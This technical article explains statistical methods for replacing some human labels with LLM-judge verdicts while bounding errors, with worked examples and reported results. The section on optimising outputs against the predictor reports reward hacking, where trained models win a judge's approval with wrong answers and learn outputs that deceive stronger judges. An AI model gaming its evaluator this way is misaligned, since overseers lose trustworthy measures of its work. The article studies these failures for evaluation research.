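Suppose the team sets ε and δ to 5% and people read 500 random answers. The judge is wrong on 65 of them. Sorting all 10,000 answers by the judge's uncertainty might give these results, using the exact binomial bound:

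| Answers the judge would label | Judge's errors in the sample | Share of the 500 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 3 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 4,500 | 9 | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| 6,000 | 16 | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| 6,001 | 17 | 3.4% | 5.1% |
| 10,000 | 65 | 13.0% | 15.7% |

The bound first exceeds 5% at the 17th error, so the judge labels 6,000 answers and people label the other 4,000. They have already read about 200 of those 4,000, so the total is about 4,300 human labels, a saving of 57%. The finished dataset probably has about 300 wrong labels, fewer than the 500 allowed, because the method has to be 95% sure of staying within the limit.

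The team checks thousands of thresholds but doesn't need to correct for the number of checks. Let u* be the first threshold at which the true error exceeds 5%. The team can go past u* only if its bound there is below 5%, which means that bound has failed. That happens at most 5% of the time, however many other thresholds the team checks. The argument works because labelling more items by machine can't remove errors, so L(u) never falls as u rises. It doesn't apply to the error rate among the machine's labels, which a batch of easy items can lower.

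The guarantee covers only the dataset the team sampled from, not answers the team collects later. It holds regardless of where the items came from or how good the uncertainty scores are.

### Measured savings

Candès and colleagues tested the method 1,000 times on each of several datasets that already had human labels, with ε and δ at 5%. GPT-4o labelled three sets of texts and stated its own confidence, and the image classifier ResNet-152 labelled photographs from ImageNet. As a simple benchmark, the third column below gives the share of items that a team could assign to the machine at random and still expect 5% errors overall, if it already knew the machine's error rate.

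| Task | Errors if the machine labels everything | Random benchmark | Labels saved by PAC labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.72% | 13% | 13.79% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.79% | 20% | 28.09% |
| Misinformation | 18.62% | 27% | 18.12% |
| ImageNet photographs | 21.69% | 23% | 59.64% |

On all four tasks, the error in the finished dataset was below 5% in at least 95% of runs. The savings depended less on the machine's accuracy than on how well its uncertainty scores identified its mistakes. GPT-4o made fewer errors on misinformation than ResNet-152 did on photographs, but its saving was less than a third as large. That saving was even below the random benchmark, because the benchmark doesn't account for a labelled sample or a safety margin.

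A fixed cutoff avoids those costs but is unreliable. When GPT-4o labelled every text where its stated uncertainty was below 10%, the finished datasets for the three text tasks had error rates of 2.95%, 10.13% and 7.07%. A stricter cutoff of 5% kept the error low on all three, but it saved only 2.65% of the human labels on the misinformation task.

Better uncertainty scores increase the saving. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case where a model is always wrong but confident on one group of items, and always right but unsure on another. People then label the second group even though the model's labels there are already correct. On the political articles, the researchers grouped the sources by political leaning and adjusted GPT-4o's uncertainty within each group to match its observed errors. This raised the saving from 13.68% to 16.72%.

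Adding a second model helped much more. GPT-4o alone saved about 14% of the labels on the articles and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone about 8%, but a system that chose between them for each article saved 41.61%. The system also learned new uncertainty scores, so only part of the gain comes from combining the models. Its training favours labels that are both correct and confident over accuracy alone, because people still have to label the items on which confidence is low, even when the model's label is correct.

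Labels can also be numbers. For sentiment scores between 0 and 1, allowing an average squared error of 0.01 (equivalent to being off by 0.1 every time) saved about 33% of the human labels.

PAC labelling is a poor choice for a team that only needs a summary figure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) used it to label failures while bounding the chance that a system still has kinds of failure nobody has seen. With a limit of 10%, the test needed 3,297 human labels on average, more than the 3,045 it needed without machine labels. Part of the permitted error had to cover the machine's mistakes, which made the test longer. A version based on prediction-powered inference needed 896 human labels, although it had to run the system on more tasks.

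### Errors in the dataset and errors among machine labels

Conformal Labeling, the method in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, instead limits the expected share of wrong labels among those it accepts. It leaves the other items for people or a stronger model to label.

The two limits can differ widely. A 5% limit on a whole dataset of 1,000 items allows 50 errors, however few items the machine labels. If it labels 500, 10% of its labels can be wrong.

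| Items the machine labels | Errors allowed by 5% of the dataset | Share of machine labels | Errors allowed by 5% of machine labels | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 50 | 5% |
| 500 | 50 | 10% | 25 | 2.5% |
| 200 | 50 | 25% | 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 5 | 0.5% |

Including correct human labels in the error rate can make the model's labels look much more accurate than they are. For the political articles, the fixed 10% cutoff left 2.95% errors in the finished dataset, comfortably within the target. But GPT-4o had labelled only 17.76% of the articles, so about one in six of its labels was wrong.

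With Conformal Labeling, the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset depends on how many labels the procedure accepts. With errors among accepted labels limited to 10%, it accepted 72.43% of Qwen3-32B's answers to general knowledge questions and 21.14% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to medical ones. About 10% of the accepted labels were wrong in both cases. If people labelled the remaining questions correctly, about 7.2% and 2.1% of the labels in the finished datasets would be wrong.

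The guarantees also differ in certainty. When δ is 5%, PAC labelling keeps the error within the limit in at least 95% of runs. Conformal Labeling keeps only the average error across runs within its limit, and single runs often exceed that limit. A team that will use its dataset as a whole should prefer PAC labelling. A team that will use the machine labels separately, for example to train another model, needs a limit on the error rate among those labels alone.

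*Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) uses random expert checks to limit the error both over a whole stream of cases and among the cases no expert reviewed. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) also chooses, as machine labels arrive, which ones people should check. On four labelling tasks from earlier work, its error rates generally stayed close to the target, though the most efficient version somewhat exceeded it on ImageNet.

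### Routing items between two models and people

A team may also have a stronger model that costs more than its usual judge but less than a person. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends PAC labelling to this case with two thresholds on one uncertainty score. A cheap model labels items with uncertainty up to the first threshold, a "thinking" model, which reasons at length before answering, labels those between the two, and people label the rest.

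HyPAC sets the thresholds on a calibration set where each item has a 90% chance of being labelled by people. It computes an upper bound on the error for every pair of thresholds on a grid, then picks the cheapest pair whose bound is at most ε. The researchers tested this with two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, and set both ε and δ to 5%. The table compares HyPAC with PAC labelling that uses only one of the models.

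| Benchmark | HyPAC's average error | HyPAC's cost saving | Cheap model and people | Thinking model and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 4.09% | 49.40% | 48.97% | 40.70% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 4.00% | 78.51% | 70.85% | 67.20% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-L5) | 4.17% | 72.55% | 62.98% | 43.49% |
| Logic puzzles (Zebra-Logic) | 4.48% | 46.10% | 43.76% | 45.39% |
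| Programming (HumanEval+) | 3.25% | 86.48% | 62.13% | 75.26% |

For HumanEval+, the paper's text gives slightly different figures, an average error of 3.47% and a saving of 86.69%.

These savings depend on how Zeng and colleagues counted costs. They set the cost of a model's label at the number of tokens (pieces of text) it generates, and the cost of a human label at 32,768 tokens, the longest output they allowed. That many tokens would cost about three US cents at the price they quote elsewhere for a larger model, 0.006 yuan per thousand output tokens. Paying a programmer to check a piece of code would cost far more. With realistic human prices, the cost of either model would hardly matter, so the team could use the thinking model for everything that people don't label. HyPAC would then lose most of its advantage over PAC labelling with the thinking model.

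The savings also don't count the labels used for calibration. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, of which 100 went to calibration, so people labelled about 90 before the method saved anything. With those labels included, the saving over all 164 problems is about 40%. Calibration would take up a smaller share of a larger dataset. The human labels also weren't strictly needed here, because the thinking model alone was right on 97.56% of the problems, although a team would have to label some problems to find that out.

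The guarantee is weaker than it looks because Zeng and colleagues' proof puts the pairs of thresholds in a single order and accounts for a failure at only one of them. With one threshold, only the bound at u* has to hold, but with two, many pairs lie just beyond the 5% limit, and a search for the pair that saves the most can pick any of them whose bound happens to be too low. Their results on MMLU-Redux suggest that this may matter. The error varied by 0.94 points around its average of 4.09%, so roughly one run in six probably exceeded 5%, compared with the one in 20 that the guarantee allows. Random variation in the 2,500 test questions explains part of this. The researchers also used a bound based on the normal approximation, which they acknowledge can fail in small samples.

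### Judges that escalate uncertain comparisons

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, apply a similar idea to judges that compare two answers. A cheap judge evaluates each pair first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the pair goes to a stronger judge. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and people can label the pair.

The guarantee covers only the verdicts the system gives. With probability at least 1 − δ, the judges agree with the human majority on at least 1 − α of the pairs they accept. The researchers set each threshold using an exact upper bound on the disagreement rate, as COIN does for single answers.

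A judge's own confidence is unreliable because it tends to be too high. Jung and colleagues instead give the judge a few examples of one annotator's preferences, record its verdict, and repeat this with examples from other annotators. They use the average probability across these simulated annotators as the confidence score. For GPT-4-turbo on one dataset, this cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 0.217 to 0.095.

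On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people about 78% of the time when it had to judge every pair. The researchers aimed for 85% agreement with δ = 10%, using 500 human labels for calibration. The system judged 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 runs. Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, both much cheaper, made more than four fifths of the judgements. The researchers also tried GPT-4-turbo alone, with the lowest threshold that reached 85% agreement on the calibration labels. It judged a similar share of pairs, 60.9%, but met the target in only 54.4% of runs.

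If people labelled the other 36.8% of pairs, up to about 9.5% of the finished dataset could disagree with the human majority. Those pairs are also harder for people. In a separate check with several annotators per pair, an average of 81.5% chose the majority answer on the pairs the system left out, compared with 90.2% on those it judged. One person's label is therefore a less dependable standard for the pairs left to people.

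Using five simulated annotators made the system 2.8 times as expensive as one pass with GPT-4-turbo. With one annotator, it cost about a third less than that pass and still judged 60.9% of pairs.

Later papers question the assumption that disagreement falls steadily as confidence rises. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, argue that it can fail in practice, and they train a separate confidence estimator. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) finds that the assumption fails as the number of candidate answers grows. Its method narrows the candidates to a shortlist that probably contains the one people prefer, then picks from the shortlist or gives no verdict. As with COIN, a team using a single judge doesn't need this assumption if it fixes the list of thresholds in advance, but the search may stop early at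 thresholds where disagreement is high, leaving more pairs for people to label.

### Using the finished dataset

A limit on the number of errors doesn't control where they occur. If 1,000 of the team's 10,000 questions are medical, the dataset can meet a 5% limit with 400 wrong labels on medical answers and 100 elsewhere, which would make 40% of the medical labels wrong. An uncertainty threshold makes such concentration more likely. When a judge is confidently wrong about one topic, its uncertainty on that topic falls below the threshold, so people rarely read those answers.

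Running PAC labelling separately on each topic would prevent this, but it takes more labels. Even if the sample contains no errors, the exact bound doesn't fall below 5% until people have labelled 59 items. If the team divided its 500 sampled labels equally among ten topics, each would have 50, too few for the judge to label any items.

Errors can also favour one system. Suppose systems A and B each wrote 5,000 of the answers, and 70% of each system's answers are acceptable. The judge wrongly passes 250 of A's bad answers and wrongly rejects 250 of B's good ones. Exactly 5% of the labels are wrong, and the overall acceptance rate is still 70%. But A appears to score 75% and B 65%, a gap of about 11 standard errors between two equally good systems. This is a realistic risk because Jung and colleagues cite evidence that language models favour their own outputs.

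Errors that favour neither system do less damage, but they make real differences look smaller. If A's true rate is 80% and B's is 60%, flipping a random 5% of labels gives 77% and 59%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states that when a machine's label is the outcome in a regression, the estimates are unbiased only if the labelling errors average zero for every combination of the explanatory variables. Different language models make different errors, so the choice of model can change the conclusion. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that this can happen even when accuracy and agreement with people are high, for instance because a model does worse on some writing styles or demographic groups. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tests for differences between two groups with the true labels,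 repeats the test with a language model's labels, and checks whether the conclusion changes.

Discarding the machine labels doesn't solve the problem, because people mostly label the uncertain items. In the PAC labelling example, suppose people would accept 80% of the 6,000 answers the judge labelled and 55% of the other 4,000, which is 70% overall. The 4,300 human labels cover all 4,000 uncertain answers but only about 300 of the rest, so the acceptance rate among them is about 57%.

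The original 500 labels are still a random sample, so the team should record which ones they are. The team can then use them to correct averages for prediction error, including comparisons between systems or topics if each has enough labels. The correction is harder when earlier labels affect which items experts see. *Collaborative Adaptive Labeling with Imperfect Labelers and Selective Expert Escalation* studies this problem when each item can get several cheap labels before an expert sees it. It proposes an estimator that combines the cheap and expert labels and, under mild conditions, converges to the true value as data accumulate.

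## When the labelled items no longer represent the untested ones

Suppose the team's cutoff selects 40% of all answers, and 4% of all answers are both selected and unaligned. The error share among the selected answers is then 4/40, or 10%. Now suppose a new version of the model makes more convincing mistakes. The cutoff still selects 40% of all answers, but 8% of all answers are now both selected and unaligned, so the error share doubles to 20%. The predicted scores look the same, so the team can't detect the change without new labels.

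The selection procedure estimates the 40% from the untested answers, so that figure is always up to date, but it estimates the 4% from the calibration labels, so that figure doesn't change while the team reuses them. The exchangeability condition rules this problem out, and Gui and colleagues also treat the model as given and fixed. PPI has the same weakness if its average prediction error comes from old labels.

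### New prompts

New prompts can make unaligned outputs more common even if the predictor works as well as before. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, studies this for the p-value used in Conformal Alignment. Let p be the unaligned share in the calibration data and r the unaligned share among the untested items. If unaligned outputs have the same distribution of scores in both, the calibration data understate the rate of wrong selections by a factor of r/p. In large samples, the worst possible FDR is

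r × min(1, α/p)

With p = 20%, r = 80% and α = 10%, the FDR can approach 40%. The bound still holds if unaligned outputs are no more common among the untested items than in the calibration data.

The null-calibrated p-values described earlier compare untested items only with unaligned calibration items, which removes the dependence on p. But the scores of unaligned outputs must still have the same distribution among the calibration items and the untested ones. In Choi's worst-case examples, a mismatch in a small fraction of those scores pushes the FDR close to 100% when there are many untested items.

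*Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* reports an experiment in which the untested molecules had core structures that the predictor had not seen in training. When the calibration molecules shared their structures with the training data, the average error was 29.8% at a limit of 10%. The predictor was more accurate on those molecules than on molecules with new structures, so too few bad calibration molecules got high scores. When the calibration molecules also had new structures, the average error was 13.9%, which was statistically consistent with the limit, but two thirds of the runs selected nothing. The difference between the two kinds of calibration was statistically clear only at a limit of 20%.

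### Weighted conformal p-values

If the team knows how the prompts have changed, it can give more weight to the calibration items that resemble the new ones. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, define the weight w(x) as how much more common an input x is among the untested items than in the calibration data. For aligned and unaligned outputs, the weighted p-value is

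pⱼ = [w(Xⱼ) + total weight of calibration items with A ≤ c and Â ≥ Âⱼ] / [w(Xⱼ) + total weight of all calibration items]

With equal weights, this is the ordinary p-value.

Suppose 160 of the team's 200 calibration questions are easy and 40 are hard, but the new questions are half easy and half hard. Easy questions get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and hard ones get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If one easy and four hard unaligned calibration answers outscore an untested answer to a hard question, the ordinary p-value is 6/201, or 0.030. The weighted p-value is (2.5 + 0.625 + 4 × 2.5)/202.5, or 0.065, so the evidence that the answer is aligned is much weaker.

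Unequal weights make the calibration data less informative, because a few heavy items dominate the result. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size here is 128, so the 200 labels provide about as much information as 128 labels from the new mix of questions. If only 10 of the 200 calibration questions were hard, each would have a weight of 10 and the effective sample size would be 38. The smallest possible p-value for a hard question would rise from about 0.005 to 10/210, or 0.048. At α = 0.10, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure could then select a hard question's answer only if it selected at least 48% of the batch. If the calibration data contained no hard questions, no weighting could correct for their absence.

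The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has no exact guarantee with weighted p-values, because the dependence between them can violate a condition it needs. Jin and Candès prove that the procedure still works in large samples, and it kept the FDR within the limit in all their experiments. They also give a more complicated procedure that computes a separate cutoff for each untested item and then removes some of the provisional selections. Its FDR guarantee is exact if the weights are known.

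The team usually has to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones. Jin and Candès bound the FDR using γ, the largest factor by which any estimated weight is too high or too low. When there are many untested items, the bound is close to αγ², where α is the FDR limit the team chose. With a 10% limit, an error factor of 1.2 raises the bound to 14.4%, and a factor of 2 raises it to 40%.

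Weighting assumes that only the inputs have changed, meaning that an answer with given features is as likely to be aligned as before. If two versions of a model answer the same prompts, the prompt weights are all 1 and the weighted p-values equal the ordinary ones, however much worse the new answers are. Adding features of the answers helps only if those features still predict alignment as they did before. In the opening example, the new model's mistakes look like good answers, so weights based on appearance can't separate the two.

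### New and stronger models

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tests a related method using calibration labels that come from another model. The method splits an answer into claims and removes low-scoring ones so that the rest are correct at a chosen rate. When GPT-4 wrote the calibration claims, the factual accuracy of Qwen3-4B's filtered answers could fall below the target, and it dropped markedly on mathematics questions. Some scoring methods held up better, but they discarded many more correct claims and behaved differently with other models.

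The researchers also replaced some of the claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and factual accuracy fell sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought accuracy back to the target, but far fewer answers had any claims left after filtering. Adding too few did not restore accuracy to the target, and a team wouldn't normally know how many to add.

The largest study of prediction for new models, *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), tested benchmark prediction, which estimates a model's score on a whole benchmark from its results on a few questions. Benchmark prediction is meant to save the cost of running the model, but it depends on old data in the same way. The study compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results from at least 84 models. Every method could use the full results of some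 "source" models but only 50 results from each "target" model.

They first chose the source models at random, which made them similar to the target models. They then used the weakest half of the models as sources and the strongest 30% as targets, which is closer to evaluating a new release. The table shows the average error in percentage points over 100 repetitions per benchmark.

| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
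|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| GP-IRT, which models question difficulty and model ability | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW, a close relative of PPI | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression learns from the source models how results on the 50 questions relate to the full score. For similar models, its error was 37% lower than the simple average's (averaged over benchmarks), but for stronger models it was about three times the simple average's. Using more questions barely reduced that error. With 200, it was still 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the simple average.

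AIPW predicts the target model's result on each question from the source models' results, then corrects the average using the target's own results. It was the only method that still beat the simple average overall for stronger models, doing so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. But its advantage shrank from 30.4% to 12.6% because the source models' results were less informative about a stronger model. Even for similar models, averaging twice as many random questions beat every method.

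A team could try to estimate when its predictions will fail. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) estimates the reliability of benchmark predictions partly from the disagreement between predictors. Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the predictors share, such as underestimating a model that is better than any in their training data.

### Optimising outputs against the predictor

Many developers train models to score well with an LLM judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as the true score plus bias and noise. Training can raise the bias instead of the true score, for example by making answers longer. PPI can remove a measured bias, but when the bias grows during training, a correction measured beforehand is too small.

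*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured this with small models on school mathematics problems. A 3-billion-parameter judge, which didn't see the correct answers, provided the reward for training a 0.5-billion-parameter model. After 150 training steps, the judge accepted 91% of the model's answers to 200 held-out problems, up from 57%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. At least 72% of the accepted answers were therefore wrong, compared with at least 42% before training.

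A better judge, with 7 billion parameters, reduced the damage. The model's accuracy stayed at 33%, and acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%. But the share of wrong answers that this judge accepted during training rose from 16% to 47%.

The same problem occurs with larger models and detailed marking criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions and compared the judge used in training with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They measured how often all three panel members rejected a criterion that the judge had newly marked as satisfied since the previous check. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between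 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

A judge's agreement with a fixed test set doesn't show how well it will work in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that some fine-tuned judges with similar agreement on a static test produced very different results when used to train models. Models trained with judges that don't reason before scoring got rising scores from those judges but falling scores from the stronger judge used as the standard. Models trained with reasoning judges scored well with the stronger judge too, but partly by learning to produce outputs that deceived it and other LLM judges.

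*Rubric Dropout* (2026) monitors training by having both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score new outputs every 20 steps. A constant gap between them may be a fixed bias, but a growing gap suggests the model is exploiting the training judge. The stronger judge can also be fooled, as Liu, Yu and colleagues' result shows, so human labels are still necessary.

Picking the answer with the highest predicted score from several is a milder form of optimisation. Suppose a model always gets a certain question wrong, and each wrong answer has a 2% chance of a high predicted score. If the team generates 20 answers independently and keeps the top-scoring one, it has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of keeping a wrong answer with a high score. The calibration answers remain comparable to the untested ones only if the team picks each of them in the same way, from 20 candidates.

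### Several outputs per prompt

Answers to the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together, so four answers to one prompt carry less information than answers to four prompts. If every sampled prompt has k answers and the correlation between their alignment scores is ICC, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1) × ICC

Suppose the team's 500 labels cover 125 prompts with four answers each, and the correlation within each prompt is 0.6. The variance is 2.8 times what the team would calculate by treating the answers as independent, so the labels give about as much precision as 179 independent ones. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points instead of 2.2. The estimated average is still unbiased, but a confidence interval that assumes independence is too narrow.

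Conformal p-values can be too small for the same reason. In an extreme case, the 200 calibration answers are all unaligned and consist of four nearly identical answers to each of 50 prompts. If an answer to a new prompt outscores all of them, its p-value is 1/201, or about 0.5%, but the chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 51, or about 2%. Calibrating on one randomly chosen answer per prompt avoids this.

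All answers to a prompt should also go into the same split. Otherwise the predictor can learn from the training split that a prompt is difficult and then do unusually well on the calibration answers to that prompt.

### Reusing one calibration split

The FDR bound holds on average over both calibration splits and batches. If the team uses one calibration split for many batches, the errors don't average out, because a split that sets the cutoff too low for one batch will probably do so for every batch.

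Bai and Jin found that reuse is more dangerous when the team picks a predictor based on the results. Suppose the team tries 20 judge prompts, each of which selects 80 calibration answers and has a true error rate of 10%. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the lowest observed error rate among the 20 will average about 4%. The team would pick that prompt and believe it was much better than the others.

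*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that researchers tuned on 15 code directories until it matched the human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched them 51.9% of the time. Cross-fitting would not have prevented this drop if people were rewriting the prompt after seeing all the labels.

### Errors in the labels

Even when the labelled items are representative, the guarantee applies only to the recorded labels, which may differ from the judgements the evaluator intended. In the opening example, 4% of all answers are selected and unaligned. If tired readers wrongly accept a quarter of those, the recorded figure will be 3%, and the apparent error share will be 7.5% instead of 10%. The procedure may then lower its cutoff and let in more unaligned answers.

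Wrongly rejecting aligned answers mostly reduces power. If the readers reject 5% of the selected answers that are aligned, they add 1.8% of all answers to the apparent errors. The error share then looks like 14.5%, so the procedure raises its cutoff unnecessarily. Having several people label each answer reduces random mistakes of both kinds, but it doesn't help if an answer's confident tone misleads all of them. The tone may also mislead the predictor, which would concentrate the lenient mistakes among high-scoring answers.

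*Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions* (2026) bounds the effect of mislabelled calibration items. If the expected mislabelling rate is e, the FDR is at most

α + m × e

where m is the number of untested items. This is a worst-case bound and quickly becomes useless. With 100 untested items and 1% of calibration labels wrong, it exceeds 100%.

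Automatic criteria can be wrong even when a judge applies them correctly. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments with the stronger judge, panel members who used the marking criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who assessed overall quality without the criteria preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less concise and less factually correct. A selection procedure calibrated on those criteria could meet its limit while choosing answers that are worse overall.

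### Checking with fresh random labels

The basic check is to have people carefully label a random sample of the selected answers. If 10 out of 100 are unaligned, the exact 95% confidence interval for the unaligned share of the selection runs from about 5% to 18%. Unlike the FDR bound, this interval describes the selection the team actually made.

An audit of 100 answers can usually detect a doubling of the error share. If the team raises an alarm when it finds 16 or more unaligned answers, it will do so 4% of the time when the true error share is 10%, and 87% of the time when it is 20%. Detecting smaller changes takes more labels. With 400, the interval around 10% is about 3 points either way. An audit of selected answers also doesn't measure how many good answers the procedure missed, so the team would need a separate sample of the rejected answers.

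If the audit finds a problem, the team can recalibrate on a random sample of all the new answers. Choi calls this sample a pilot and proves that using it restores the FDR bound without relying on the old labels. Combining the pilot with the old labels can increase power, but this is safe only if unaligned outputs have the same score distribution in both sets. Choi also derives a correction that makes any combination safe, but the corrected method never selects an answer that the pilot alone would not select.

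PPI stays valid after the answers change if its labels are a fresh random sample of the current answers, because the correction then measures the judge's current errors. Suppose training against the judge has raised its pass rate from 69% to 85%, while readers would still accept 70% of the answers. The old correction of +0.01 gives an estimate of 86%. In a fresh sample of 200 labelled answers, the judge typically passes 36 that readers reject and rejects 6 that they accept. The new correction is (6 − 36)/200, or −0.15, which gives an estimate of 70%.

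The judge's new mistakes only make the estimate less precise. The standard error rises from 2.6 percentage points to 3.1, almost the 3.2 the team would get from the 200 labels alone.

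## How many labels are saved and when the saving pays

When a judge's predictions barely improve an estimate, as in the last example, a team that pays for the judge might do better to spend the money on a few more human labels. The right choice depends on how many human labels the predictions replace, what each prediction costs, and how many human labels it takes to build the predictor.

### Early results and noisy labels

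Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, measured the saving before language models were commonly used as judges. They collected 10,000 human judgements of machine-written summaries and answers, and combined them with automatic metrics such as ROUGE. Their estimator, essentially PPI++ with unlimited predictions, cut the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%, depending on the task and the system. They also proved that, for given variances and a given correlation, no other unbiased estimator using the same metric has a lower worst-case variance, so a different formula would not have helped much.

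Those metrics are now outdated, but Chaganty and colleagues also worked out how disagreement between annotators limits the saving, and that limit still applies. Let γ be the variance among people's judgments of the same output, divided by the variance of the average judgment across outputs. Even a perfect prediction of the average judgment has a squared correlation of only 1/(1 + γ) with single labels. For ratings of a summary's overall quality, γ was 1.00, so predictions could save at most half the labels.

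Asking annotators a different question can raise this limit. When people corrected each summary and the score was the amount of editing, γ fell to 0.36 and the limit rose to 74%. But a correction cost about 40 cents, compared with 15 cents for a rating. Corrections needed about a third fewer labels to reach the same precision relative to how much the summaries differed, but the total bill would still have been about 80% higher. A larger percentage saving from predictions therefore doesn't always mean a cheaper evaluation.

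### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how much a judge can save when the model it evaluates may be better than the judge itself. Their main theorem has four conditions:

- The human label and the judge's verdict are both pass or fail.
- The labelled items are a random sample.
- The estimator is unbiased and uses only the labels and the verdicts.
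- The judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model passes.

Under these conditions, the judge can't reduce the number of labels by more than half, however many verdicts it gives.

The first part of the proof shows that PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator in this setting, so the saving can't exceed ρ². The second part shows that ρ² is at most 0.5. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are acceptable, and the judge agrees with the readers 90% of the time. The most useful judge of this kind rejects every unacceptable answer, so all its mistakes are rejections of acceptable ones. It rejects 20% of the answers, half of them wrongly, which gives a ρ² of 0.44.

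More generally, if b is the model's pass rate, the fourth condition implies

ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b)

This limit approaches 0.5 as b approaches 100%. At a pass rate of 70%, it is only 0.29.

The limit is lower still if the judge marks answers by comparing them with its own. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the evaluated model is right wherever the judge is right. Then whenever the model is wrong, the judge has made the same mistake and marks the answer correct. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a judge can save at most a ninth of the labels if it is right more than half the time.

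They also calculated the largest possible savings on real data. On MMLU, where each judge's own answers replaced the answer key, the saving exceeded half the labels only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker LLaMA-2-7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, GPT-4's verdicts could save nearly half the labels for some models, but never a full half. On TruthfulQA, the saving was less than half even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

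Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped in every MMLU comparison tested. With probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B, the saving was still below half for Claude 3.5, which is stronger than the judge, but slightly above half for Llama 3 70B, which is weaker. Results changed little when MMLU was divided into its 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the saving stayed below half in every subject.

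### Whether the limit covers fitted predictors

The theorem about judges weaker than the model usually doesn't apply to the team's predictor, which learns from human labels, because the fourth condition is easy to break. A rule that passes every answer agrees with the readers exactly as often as the model passes, so the theorem covers only judges that agree with people no more often than that rule does.

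A fitted pass-or-fail predictor will beat the rule if it can identify any group of answers that are more likely to be bad than good. The judge in the running example does this, agreeing with the readers on 87% of answers when 70% are acceptable. Its ρ² is still only 0.48, so a larger saving is possible when the theorem doesn't apply, but it isn't guaranteed.

Dorner and colleagues extend the theorem to better judges. If the judge's error rate is ε times the model's failure rate, with ε no greater than 1, the saving is at most 1 − ε/2. The judge in the running example is wrong on 13% of answers and the model fails on 30%, so ε is 0.43 and the saving is at most 78%, far more than the judge actually saves.

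For predictors that give calibrated probabilities, the theorem adds nothing to measuring ρ² directly. It follows from the proof that the theorem's condition holds exactly when ρ² is at most 1 − 1/(2b). The team would therefore need to know ρ² to check whether the theorem applies, and ρ² already gives the saving.

Saving more than half the labels takes a very good predictor, especially when the model being evaluated is also good. Suppose 90% of the model's answers are acceptable, and a predictor rejects 10% of the answers, with about three quarters of those rejections correct. The predictor agrees with the readers 95% of the time, but its ρ² is only 0.52. Dorner and colleagues accept that savings beyond half are possible when judging is much easier than the task, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator.

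### The cost of predictions

The ρ² rule counts labels and treats predictions as free. To include their price, let r be the cost of one prediction divided by the cost of one human label. Suppose the team labels n answers and gets predictions for M answers, including the labelled ones. The variance of PPI++ with the best weight can be written as

Var(θ̂) = σA² × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/M]

and the total cost, measured in human labels, is n + rM. More labels reduce the first term and more predictions reduce the second. For any target precision, the cheapest combination has

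M/n = ρ / √(r(1 − ρ²))

and its cost, relative to an evaluation with human labels alone, is

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√r)²

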